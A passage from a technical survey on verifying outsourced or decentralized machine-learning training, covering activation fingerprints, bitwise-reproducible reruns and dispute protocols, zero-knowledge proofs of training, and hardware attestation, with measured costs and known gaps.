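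TOPLOC therefore records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. To save space, it stores a polynomial that passes through their positions and values. With two activations, the polynomial would be a straight line. If position 3 has the value 5 and position 7 has the value 13, the line is *y* = 2*x* − 1. TOPLOC would then store only 2 and −1, and anyone could put in position 3 and get back 5. The real version uses whole numbers and remainders to avoid rounding, and it takes up 258 bytes.

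The verifier runs the same model on the finished text, finds the largest activations and compares them with the values from the polynomial. For bfloat16, it accepts up to 38 mismatched exponents. Where the exponents match, it also checks that the mean and median differences between the fractions are within set limits. Checking takes much less time than generating the text because the verifier processes all the tokens at once, while the original computer had to produce them one by one.

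In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Results stayed within the limits when the team used different GPUs or divided the model among them differently.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used these fingerprints in reinforcement learning with a model of 32 billion weights. Anyone could contribute a computer to generate answers to mathematics and programming problems. Creating the fingerprints slowed the contributors' machines by only about 1%.

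The fingerprints alone would not have stopped all shortcuts. A contributor could write the answers with a small, fast model and then run the large one once over the finished text to obtain valid activations. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked how likely the large model was to choose each token. In an honest answer, most of these probabilities are close to 1, while text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0. To catch contributors who stopped early to save work, the verifiers required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end where the large model's probability of stopping was above 0.1. A fixed formula assigned the problems, so contributors couldn't pick the easy ones.

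Generating answers took most of the computation in this project, so it was worth giving that work to strangers. Trusted machines computed the updates to the weights. TOPLOC can show that a contributor used the right model, but it does not check how anyone changed the weights. A project like Covenant, whose participants compute the updates themselves, would still need replay or some other evidence for those updates.

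## The case for exact reruns with matching hashes

Verifiers who rerun training need a tolerance only because two honest runs of the same training can differ in the last digits. Supporters of *bitwise reproducibility* want to remove these differences, so that honest runs give identical bits on any hardware. A verifier could then rerun a step, hash the result, and require the hash to match the trainer's.

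The relay passes a trainer if the new hash differs from the old one, so almost any file will do. An exact rerun instead requires the hash to match that of the file the agreed computation produces. A noisy copy fails however faint the noise, because the check allows no tolerance. Unlike in the relay, the strength of the hash function matters, because a cheater who could find a second file with the right hash would pass.

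Exact matching also saves work because nobody has to calibrate tolerance limits for each type of GPU. A verifier needs the full checkpoint at the start of an interval but only a 32-byte hash of the one at the end.

The difficulty is getting identical bits. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that returns 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

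### Copying the trainer's rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that keeps the usual GPU operations but controls the rounding. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes them.

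Rounding fails when a value lies near a halfway point. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU gives 2.501 and the verifier's gives 2.499, they get 3 and 2, so a difference of 0.002 becomes a difference of 1. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions. It records "up" for 2.501, and the verifier follows the log and rounds 2.499 up to 3.

The verifier shouldn't copy every rounding decision the trainer makes. If the trainer gets 2.98 and the verifier gets 3.01, both should round to 3. The trainer rounds up to reach 3, but a verifier that also rounded up would get 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when a value is near a halfway point and logs "ignore" otherwise. Each entry is up, down or ignore, so five entries have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and fit in one byte, which has 256 values.

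Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of Nvidia GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pairing of trainer and verifier produced identical weights with the method, but not with rounding alone, without the log. With the method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and verification 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

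The log takes up a lot of space. For ResNet-50, it takes 96 megabytes per step after compression. Over the test run's approximately 78,200 steps, that adds up to roughly 7.5 terabytes for a model that fits in 100 megabytes. For GPT-2, the log takes 20 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the 2.78 gigabytes of model weights that Proof-of-Learning would have to store. The verifier used only 20 to 25 log entries per step, but the trainer can't tell beforehand which ones the verifier will need.

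The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice among slightly different models. A trainer who knows the verifier's GPU could work out which values are close to a halfway point on both machines and choose which way to round each one. Ten such values would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different models. The trainer would still have to do all the training on the agreed data. Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding differences changed the model less than reordering the training data did, so they doubt that a trainer could use them to plant a particular backdoor. They leave a full analysis to future work.

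### Fixing the order of every operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library of reproducible operators from Gensyn, a decentralized machine learning company. RepOps prevents numerical differences between reruns by always performing additions in the same order.

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in training. Each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, and none depends on the others. A GPU can therefore compute thousands of them at once, in any order, without affecting the result. Within each sum, RepOps adds the products one at a time in a fixed order, so every GPU rounds at the same steps.

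This leaves some of the GPU's parallel hardware idle, especially when the matrices are small. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer training took with RepOps than with Nvidia's standard operators:

| GPU | DistilBERT (66 million weights) | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4, 16 GB | 258% longer | 374% longer | not tested |
| A100, 40 GB | 312% longer | 67% longer | not tested |
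| A100, 80 GB | not tested | not tested | 126% longer (fine-tuning only) |

The library handled only 32-bit arithmetic and programs that run on a single GPU, which rules out most large training runs.

Gensyn's later paper, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on a single Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the same bits.

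Fixing the order of additions was not enough to make results match across hardware. Hardware can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation that rounds once, or in two that round separately. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 gives 0.01 if the machine rounds once, but 0 if it rounds the product, 1.21, to 1.2 before subtracting. RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes all other hardware do the same.

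Random numbers can also differ between chips, because each type of chip has its own generator. RepOps computes every random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result is the same on any chip. An audit on one device has to process the same examples in the same order as the original 48 GPUs, so the training data form a single fixed sequence however many GPUs share the work.

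The main drawback is slow training. In the main part of the run, a step took 28 seconds and processed about 4.7 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, each GPU performed roughly 3 × 10¹³ useful operations per second, less than a tenth of what an H100 can plausibly reach in ordinary training. Reproducibility may not account for the whole gap. The team had already sped up training by using 8-bit whole numbers for most multiplications; without this change, each step would have taken about 70% longer. Sums of whole numbers need no rounding, so their order doesn't affect the result.

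Replaying a step takes far longer on one device than on 48, and a single H100 running at the original per-device speed would need about 22 minutes. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, so replaying the steps from one checkpoint to the next would take that GPU about 37 hours. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. To check the whole run, they would together have to repeat all of its computation, and a small amount of tampering could go unnoticed in any step that nobody checked.

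The model scored 50.1 on a set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo was trained on ten times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reproducible arithmetic lowered the score.

Verifiers may be able to avoid slow operators by imitating the trainer's hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that a model running on Nvidia GPUs at full speed can give exactly reproducible outputs. Whoever runs the model has to record details such as the GPU type, the exact weights and how the GPUs divided the work. The software must also avoid operations in which several processors add to the same number in whatever order they finish. A verifier can then reproduce the outputs on identical GPUs or by simulating the GPUs' rounding in software. Simulation is slow, but it is practical for a verifier who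 checks only a few random samples. These results do not cover training.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If honest runs match exactly, a mismatch proves that someone made a mistake or cheated, but it doesn't show who. Rerunning everything a third time would show who, but would take a lot of computation. Arun and colleagues designed a protocol called Verde that finds who was wrong by recomputing a single operation.

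The client gives the same job to two or more trainers, who each return the hash of their final checkpoint. If the hashes differ, the dispute goes to a *referee*, who can be the client or anyone else with a modest computer. The referee looks for a step where both trainers started from the same checkpoint but ended with different ones.

Suppose the job has a million steps, and one trainer cheated at step 700,000. The referee can find this step by repeatedly halving the range:

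1. The hashes at step 500,000 match, so the problem came later.
2. The hashes at step 750,000 differ, so it came earlier than that.
3. The hashes at step 625,000 match, so it lies between 625,000 and 750,000.

Each comparison halves the number of suspects. After 20 comparisons only one step remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

The trainers won't have a hash for every step. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer, so a million hashes would take about 174 days. Verde's trainers keep perhaps 100 checkpoints, 10,000 steps apart, and send all 100 hashes at once. After the referee finds the first mismatch, both trainers rerun the 10,000 steps before it and save a checkpoint every 100 steps. They then rerun the 100 steps before the new first mismatch and save a checkpoint at every step.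 The search takes three rounds instead of 20 halvings, and each trainer repeats about 1% of its work.

More checkpoints mean less rerunning but more storage. For the 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit precision, 100 copies of the weights take up 3.2 terabytes, and saving AdamW's averages too would triple that. Twenty checkpoints would need a fifth of the space, but each trainer would have to repeat about 5% of the run in a dispute.

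The referee could now recompute the disputed step, but it would need the whole model and a powerful GPU. Verde narrows the dispute further. Each trainer lists every operation in the step, with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The checkpoint hash is the Merkle root of this list, so a trainer can't change the list during the dispute. The referee finds the first entry on which the trainers disagree and decides between them in one of three ways:

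- **They disagree about the operation.** The referee compares both versions with the model that the client specified.
- **They disagree about an input.** The input came from the starting checkpoint or an earlier operation, and the trainers have already agreed on both. The referee checks which version matches.
- **They disagree about the output.** The referee performs the operation and compares the result.

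Only the third case requires machine-learning computation. This computation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, and the referee can split a large matrix multiplication into smaller parts.

Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one trainer is honest. Dishonest trainers can't outvote the honest one, as a majority could in a committee. But if all the trainers are dishonest, the client may accept a false result. For example, if two trainers agree to return the same noisy copy, their hashes match and no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues recognize that the protocol needs a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, such as from renting machines in the same datacenter.

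It also requires at least two complete training runs. At the speed that Arun and colleagues measured for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, two runs with RepOps use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. The sampled replay in *OVIG*'s main example adds only 14.3%. A client could combine the two ideas by having verifiers exactly replay a random sample of steps and calling in a referee only if a hash doesn't match.

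Srivastava and colleagues also suggest using binary search to find the disputed part of the training, but with only one trainer at first. A client who becomes suspicious asks an auditor to repeat the training, and a judge recomputes the disputed part. An honest trainer would have to train the model only once, but the client would have no independent check until someone asked for an audit.

### Gensyn's products in late 2026

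Gensyn originally planned to use its Verde protocol in an open market for training. The company's summary of the protocol, *Verde*, describes a worldwide market in which anyone could offer computing power, from a datacenter to a MacBook.

The products it released in 2026 use reproducible operators mainly to run existing models. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, presents software that produces an answer and a receipt linking that answer to the model, prompt and settings. Another person can rerun the job to confirm that the answer is the same. At its release in March 2026, the software supported more than 40 open models.

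The following month, Gensyn opened Delphi, a market where people bet on future events and AI models decide which bets win. Anyone can rerun a model's decision, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Gensyn now states its mission on its home page as *machines that predict the future*.

Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* reports more than 230,000 model trainings on Gensyn's test network, but this figure doesn't show how many were verified. The best public evidence for exact reruns in training is still the Open-1B run, which Gensyn carried out itself. That run shows that the arithmetic works at that size, but it doesn't test how the dispute process would handle strangers who want to cheat.

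### Matching hashes in a blockchain

Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, propose a blockchain that depends on exact reruns. Its miners train models instead of solving Bitcoin's puzzles. They divide each training job into stages, and every stage gives the miner a chance to add a block:

1. The miner prepares a block that contains the hash of the current weights and identifies the miner.
2. The hash of this block determines the order of the training data.
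3. The miner trains for one stage and hashes the new weights, then hashes the result together with the previous block's hash. If the final number falls below a threshold, the block is valid.
4. The other miners rerun the stage and accept the block only if their weights have the same hash.

The second step makes a stolen result useless, because a thief would have to put a different name in the block, which would change the order of the data and therefore the trained weights. Miners also work on different jobs, whereas in Proof-of-Deep-Learning they all train the same model and only the winner's work is useful.

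Most stages don't produce a block, so the network as a whole never checks them. Instead, when a miner finishes a job, each member of a small committee chooses some stages at random, reruns them and compares the hashes.

A lazy committee member might approve everything without rerunning it. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues have the miner choose a secret flag of 0, 1 or 2 for each stage, which affects the order of the data. A committee member has to report the flag, and finds it by rerunning the stage with one flag after another until the hash matches. There is an extra reward for finding a 1 or a 2. Most flags are 0, so this usually takes one attempt.

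All of this assumes that honest miners get identical weights. Cao and colleagues suggest in a footnote that miners could use the same software version or compare only the most significant bits, but neither is enough. Srivastava and colleagues got different models on three types of GPU, even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Comparing only the most significant bits fails when nearly equal values, such as 2.499 and 2.501, fall on opposite sides of a rounding point. SEDULity would therefore need reproducible operators or rounding logs, and either would slow it down.

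The simulation doesn't test this problem, because its 1,000 miners don't train any models. But it suggests that checking need not use most of the network's computing power. With the best settings, 86.8% of the simulated computation went to new training, and the rest to verification and repeated work.

### Checking steps on the trainer's own machine

Replaying a step on the computer that first ran it avoids most hardware differences. Liu and Sharma use this idea in Training Witnesses, the system mentioned earlier for its projected fingerprints. A recording program runs beside the training software and creates a signed record for every step:

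1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer state and the data batch.
2. The training step runs, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The program uses the record so far, together with a secret, to decide whether to check the step. In the tests, it checked 1% of steps.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the old weights and optimizer state, runs the step again and compares the results. It also records one randomly chosen weight.
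5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one and replaces the signing key.

The trainer doesn't learn which steps the program will check until the results are in the record. The trainer also can't keep restarting until the selection of steps is favorable, because the verifier allows one attempt per registered run and rejects any run the trainer abandons.

The program must also prevent the trainer from hiding data inside the training code. It extracts a self-contained version of the training step, which receives only the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. It also measures the size of this code, because a very large file could contain its own training set.

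The verifier checks the signatures, confirms that every step starts where the last one ended, and makes sure the program chose the steps correctly, all without rerunning any training. It also calculates the delivered model's hash and looks for it in the record. One processor core can do this as the records arrive, without storing them all.

#### How the projection limits cheating

Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so the system hashes only their projection. Suppose a row has three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the fixed table that multiplies them has a single column, so that the projection is

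(*a* + 2*b* + 2*c*) / 3.

Changing one weight always changes this number, so a cheater who wants to keep it the same must change at least two, for example by adding 2 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b*. Liu and Sharma prove that with *l* columns, a hidden change must affect at least *l* + 1 weights in a row.

This guarantee is weak by itself. With 100 columns, a hidden change could affect as few as 101 weights out of a billion, and the program, which samples one weight, would detect it about once in ten million checks. The evidence for the projection therefore comes largely from experiments. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its answers to selected texts without changing its projection or its other answers. The projection exposed every altered model they reported.

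Those comparisons allowed relative differences of 0.00001 to account for rounding. But the protocol has the verifier hash the projection, and a rounding difference would change the hash completely. A verifier with different hardware would need the projection itself or a reproducible way to calculate it.

#### Test results

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, including runs that split the work between two GPUs. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The slowdown is far smaller than with RepOps, mainly because the training uses ordinary operators and the program repeats only one step in a hundred.

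In the tests, the system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model. The researchers spread the bad data evenly over the run, which gave the system many chances to find it. If 300 steps contain bad data, the chance that checking 1% of steps misses all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a cheater packs the bad data into five steps, the chance rises to about 95%. Checking more steps would help but would slow the training.

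#### The obfuscated program

The recording program runs on a machine that the trainer fully controls, so the trainer could forge the entire record if it could extract the signing secrets or alter the program without detection. Liu and Sharma try to prevent this with *white-box cryptography*, which scrambles a program so that its owner can run it but can't find the secrets inside. They assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate the scrambled part.

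The software is the weakest part of the system. Liu and Sharma gave it to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked the agent to produce a false record. The agent failed after eight hours, but they describe this as a minimal exercise, not a full security audit. Earlier work using the technique is also discouraging, since the white-box version of the AES cipher that they cite dates from 2002 and other cryptographers broke it in 2004. An attacker would need to succeed only once to forge records for any number of runs, at least until the developers replaced the program.

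Another proposed version replaces the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs, but the proofs take much more computation. The low overheads come from the version with the scrambled program, so they depend on its secrets staying secret.

### Showing the data to a verifier

Anyone who reruns a training step needs the starting weights and the data. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a secret model could accept only auditors it trusts with the weights. Verde's referee has access to the training data, SEDULity's miners download it, and Gensyn published all the data for Open-1B. A hospital that isn't allowed to share its records couldn't use any of these methods with outside verifiers.

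Training Witnesses lets the trainer keep the data, because the replay runs on the trainer's own machine. The record contains only fingerprints, one for every run of *L* consecutive tokens in a batch. A verifier can search these for particular passages. Suppose *L* is 2 and a batch contains the tokens 5, 3 and 8. A simplified fingerprint could multiply the first token of each pair by 10 and add the second, which gives 53 and 38. To check whether the model trained on the pair (3, 8), a verifier calculates 38 and looks for it in the record.

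The verifier can also check whether the trainer excluded certain text, such as benchmark questions. If the record is genuine and none of the fingerprints match, those exact passages were not in the data. A paraphrase would have different fingerprints, so the search wouldn't find it.

These searches reveal some information about private data. An outsider who can guess a sentence from a patient's file could calculate its fingerprints and confirm the guess, as with any hash of predictable data. The trainer could keep the record private, but then fewer people could check the claim.

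## The case for cryptographic proofs and for attested hardware

A hospital that cannot share its records with a verifier has two other ways to show that it trained a model. It can provide a *proof of training*, a cryptographic proof that the new weights result from a stated computation. Or it can train on a processor that signs a statement about the program it ran, a method called *attestation*. In both cases, the verifier checks a small amount of evidence without rerunning any of the training.

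Supporters of proofs point out that the verifier needs to trust only mathematics and public software, not a committee or a hardware maker. Supporters of attestation reply that proofs still take far too much computation, while attested hardware can run large models today at close to normal speed.

### Turning a training step into equations

A proof system works with equations between whole numbers, so the trainer first has to put the training step into that form. Take the earlier example of a weight of 0.5000, a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, which together give a new weight of 0.4980. Multiplying all four numbers by 10,000 gives 5,000, 2,000, 100 and 4,980. The new weight is correct if

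10,000 × (5,000 − 4,980) = 100 × 2,000.

Both sides equal 200,000. If the trainer claimed a new weight of 4,990, the left side would be 100,000. The division usually leaves a remainder, so the real equation includes one, along with a check that it is small enough.

Equations like this are *constraints*. The gradient must satisfy its own constraints, which cover every multiplication and addition in running the model and working backward from the loss. The arithmetic takes place in a *finite field*, where the system divides every result by a fixed prime number and keeps the remainder. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prime of about 2²⁵⁴. This arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions doesn't matter and the verifier needs no tolerance. However, the proof covers a whole-number version of the training, not the bfloat16 calculation that a GPU normally performs.

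Some functions don't reduce to a few multiplications, such as the exponentials that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. For these, the system publishes a table of correct input-output pairs, with each pair written as a single number. The trainer then proves that all its secret pairs appear in the table. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the trainer's secret list is 4, 4, 9. The verifier picks a random number β, and the trainer shows that

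1/(β + 4) + 1/(β + 4) + 1/(β + 9) = 2/(β + 4) + 1/(β + 9).

The left side has one term for each secret number. The right side has terms only for numbers in the table, each multiplied by how often that number occurs among the secret ones. Because 5 is not in the table, a secret 5 would add a term to the left side with no match on the right, and the two sides would differ for almost every β. Liao and colleagues split each exponential into five smaller ones, so that each needs a table of only 65,536 entries.

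### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. Proof systems often check these with *sumcheck*, a method from the early 1990s. Suppose a trainer has committed to the secret numbers 3, 5, 4 and 6 and claims that they add up to 18. The trainer treats them as values of a formula,

f(x, y) = 3 + x + 2y,

which gives 3, 5, 4 and 6 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then runs as follows:

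1. The trainer adds up the two cases for y and sends the result, g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 8 + 2x. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 10 = 18.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 22.
3. The trainer sends h(y) = f(7, y) = 10 + 2y. The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 12 = 22.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and calculates h(4) = 18. The trainer proves from the commitment that f(7, 4) is also 18.

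A trainer who claimed a total of 19 would have to send a formula other than 8 + 2x in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost certainly leaves the trainer with another false claim in the next round. The last false claim contradicts the commitment. Each round halves the number of values, so a sum of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. Real systems also hide the formulas because they reveal information about the secret numbers.

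The verifier doesn't have to be online, because the trainer can derive each choice the verifier would have made at random by hashing the messages so far. The same method was unsafe for choosing which stretches of training to audit, but here a cheater's odds are much worse. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, calculate about 127 bits of security for a system built from these parts.

### From different hashes to a proven relation

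The trainer still publishes a short commitment to each model, as in the relay. Some proof systems use Merkle roots for this. Others use commitments based on elliptic curves, which make it easier to prove the value of a formula such as f at a random point. The difference lies in what the verifier learns about the two models. The hash comparison shows only that

H(old weights) ≠ H(new weights).

A proof of training shows that the committed values satisfy

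new weights = Train(old weights, data, settings).

A noisy copy passes the first check but not the second, because the added noise doesn't satisfy the update equations.

*ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of models made of decision trees, sets out three requirements for such a proof. An honest trainer must always be able to produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces one must know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm derives from it. The proof must reveal nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments. The training method itself is usually public because the verifier's software has to encode it, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

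The verifier must still confirm that the commitments belong to the model it handed out and the one it received. Otherwise the proof has the same gap as the relay, where nobody opens the first hash. The data need a separate check. According to *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), research on proofs of training normally assumes an authenticated dataset that the trainer cannot invent or alter. Inventing data wouldn't help a free-rider much, though, because it would still have to train on that data and then prove the training, which takes far more work than the training itself.

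### Joining the proofs of many steps

A run of 1,000 steps could produce 1,000 separate proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with *recursion*. Checking a proof is a computation, so a trainer can prove that the check succeeded. The second proof therefore shows that the trainer carried out step 2 correctly and that the proof of step 1 is valid. The third proof does the same for step 3 and the second proof, and so on. The verifier checks only the last proof, whose size doesn't grow with the number of steps.

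Their system, Kaizen, proved the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step used 16 images and took 22 minutes to prove, about 43 times faster than with general-purpose recursive proofs. The proof was 1.36 megabytes, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. In 2025, Li and Fan's *SUMMER* applied recursive proofs to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time.

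### Measured costs

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published ZKAudit, which handled small image classifiers. Liang and colleagues compile the figures for these two systems and for the published version of Kaizen, which is faster than the first version. The last two rows show how much larger the models had become by 2025.

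| System | Model | Weights | Committing | Proving | Checking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 3,690 s | 600 s | 30 s | 350 MB |
| ZKAudit, per step | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | included in proving | 328 s | 0.006 s | 9 KB |
| Kaizen, per step | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 218 s | 882 s | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| Liao and colleagues, one step on one example | Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 156 s | 122 s | 1.87 s | 136 MB of commitments |
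| Liao and colleagues, one step on one example | OPT | 13 billion | 554 s | 249 s | 3.73 s | 233 MB of commitments |

The number of weights is a poor guide to proving time. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* reports that another system, zkDL, proves a training step in under a second for a network with 10 million weights, about as many as VGG-11. But VGG-11 needs more arithmetic per weight because it applies each weight at many places in an image, and Kaizen also has to prove that the previous proof was valid.

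Liao and colleagues scaled their proof to a model with 13 billion weights, partly by using *LoRA*, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. The proof must still cover the forward pass through the whole model and the backward pass of the gradients. They ran the proof on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

These results cover one step on one example. A modest fine-tuning run might have 1,000 steps of 32 examples each. If proving time grew in proportion, proving that run for the 13-billion-weight OPT model would take an A100 about 92 days, not counting the commitments. Ordinary LoRA training on the same number of examples would take a day at most. The system also proves the steps separately instead of recursively, so the verifier would need about 33 hours at 3.73 seconds per example.

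zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, avoids this growth because, despite its name, it proves a test result rather than the training. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses the test text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it without revealing the weights. For 512 tokens, they estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. They obtained these times by measuring the main operations separately and adding them up, not by timing a complete proof.

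Such a proof would suit buyers who pay for results, and the relay could use it instead of encrypted scoring. 100 test questions would take about 3.6 hours to prove at 131 seconds each, and every other participant could then check the score in under a minute.

### A proof design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for much larger runs in June 2026. They cite an estimate that proving a whole run with existing methods would multiply its computation by about 500,000. At that rate, one day of training would tie up the same hardware for almost 1,400 years. Their design proves only randomly chosen pieces of the run. It is meant for governments that want to check what AI companies report about their training, such as the total computation used:

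1. Before training, the company publishes a commitment to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure.
2. At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tables of intermediate numbers in each layer, and the company publishes them.
3. A device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between servers. This gives the auditor some evidence that the company didn't produce itself.
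4. The auditor picks a step, a table and some entries in it, after the company has fixed the roots.
5. The company reruns that step on its own GPUs. It then proves that the chosen entries match the published roots and follow from the committed inputs.

Unlike the earlier systems, this one would prove the GPU's actual bfloat16 arithmetic, including the rounding. The rerun has to match the original bit for bit, so the company needs deterministic software, as in the exact reruns described earlier. The auditor doesn't rerun anything or see the weights.

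Proving a single multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. Checking every table entry for one step of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-weight model, would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. Sampling reduces this to 2.6 × 10¹³, mainly by checking only 4,605 entries in most tables. If at least 1% of a table's entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance rises to about 63%.

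Even with sampling, proving one full step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The paper therefore suggests full proofs for only ten of a run's 100,000 steps. Another 10,000 proofs would each cover a single operation, and 600 would cover one or more layers. Together, the proofs would cost about $326,000 for a run with a $100 million budget. If the auditor spread them randomly over the run, a company that falsified only five steps would have about a 59% chance that no proof fell on any of those steps.

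Only part of this has been measured. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s and found that deterministic software made each step take 1.6% to 8.2% longer. The proving times, costs, final proof size of about 200 kilobytes and total overhead of 2% to 10% for the company are projections. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

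The design covers pre-training for *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are now common in frontier AI development. The design also leaves training across several datacenters for later, so it couldn't verify a run like Covenant or Agora. It doesn't cover traffic between GPUs inside one server either.

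The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a cryptographic proof of a language model's backward pass in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. If that is impractical, the authors would have to redesign the protocol. They also expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected chip errors in a run of this size, and an auditor who found one could not yet distinguish it from tampering.

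### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot normally read or change. The evidence builds up in stages:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
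3. The software, in this case an agreed training program, hashes the starting weights and the data, trains the model and hashes the new weights.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a short string from the program. The program uses the string to commit to the hashes from stage 3, along with a random number from the verifier that prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
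5. The verifier follows the signatures back to the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the hash of the agreed program. It then checks that the hashes of the old and new models match the files it has.

The result is a signed statement that a particular program turned one particular file into another. A noisy copy fails because its hash doesn't match the one in the report. But the verifier has to inspect the program carefully. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the measurement covers the software loaded at launch. A program that later downloaded and ran other code could add noise instead of training and still have the right measurement.

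Attested training on a GPU requires two reports, one from the computer's main processor and one from the GPU. In the system that the Blackwell benchmark describes, Intel's TDX provides the protection on the main processor, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the chain of signatures is verified. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that ordinary GPU programs run unchanged.

### Speed and gaps on current GPUs

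Most of the slowdown comes from moving data. *Confidential LLM Inference* finds that the main causes are encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the GPU and a short extra delay whenever the GPU starts an operation. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that models run at close to normal speed on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, when they spend most of their time on calculation. Work that moves a lot of data slows down more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a test in which switching between models took longer in protected mode and the system handled fewer requests.

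All these tests ran models that had already been trained. Training on one GPU should also stay close to normal speed, because the weights and optimizer state remain in the GPU's memory between steps. Training across several GPUs is harder on the H100, whose direct links to other GPUs are unencrypted. Either the gradients must go through the main processor, which is slower, or the security guarantee must rest on the assumption that all the wiring inside the server is private.

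The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both the memory and the links, but attestation is still incomplete on servers where several customers share the switches between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* finds that a customer can verify the state of the GPUs, but not the software that manages the switches or the routes programmed into them, both of which the server's operator controls.

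### When the trainer owns the machine

Attestation was developed largely for cloud computing, where a customer wants protection from the company that runs the server. That company has physical access to the machine but usually little reason to take it apart. In decentralized training, the trainer has physical access and may profit from a false report.

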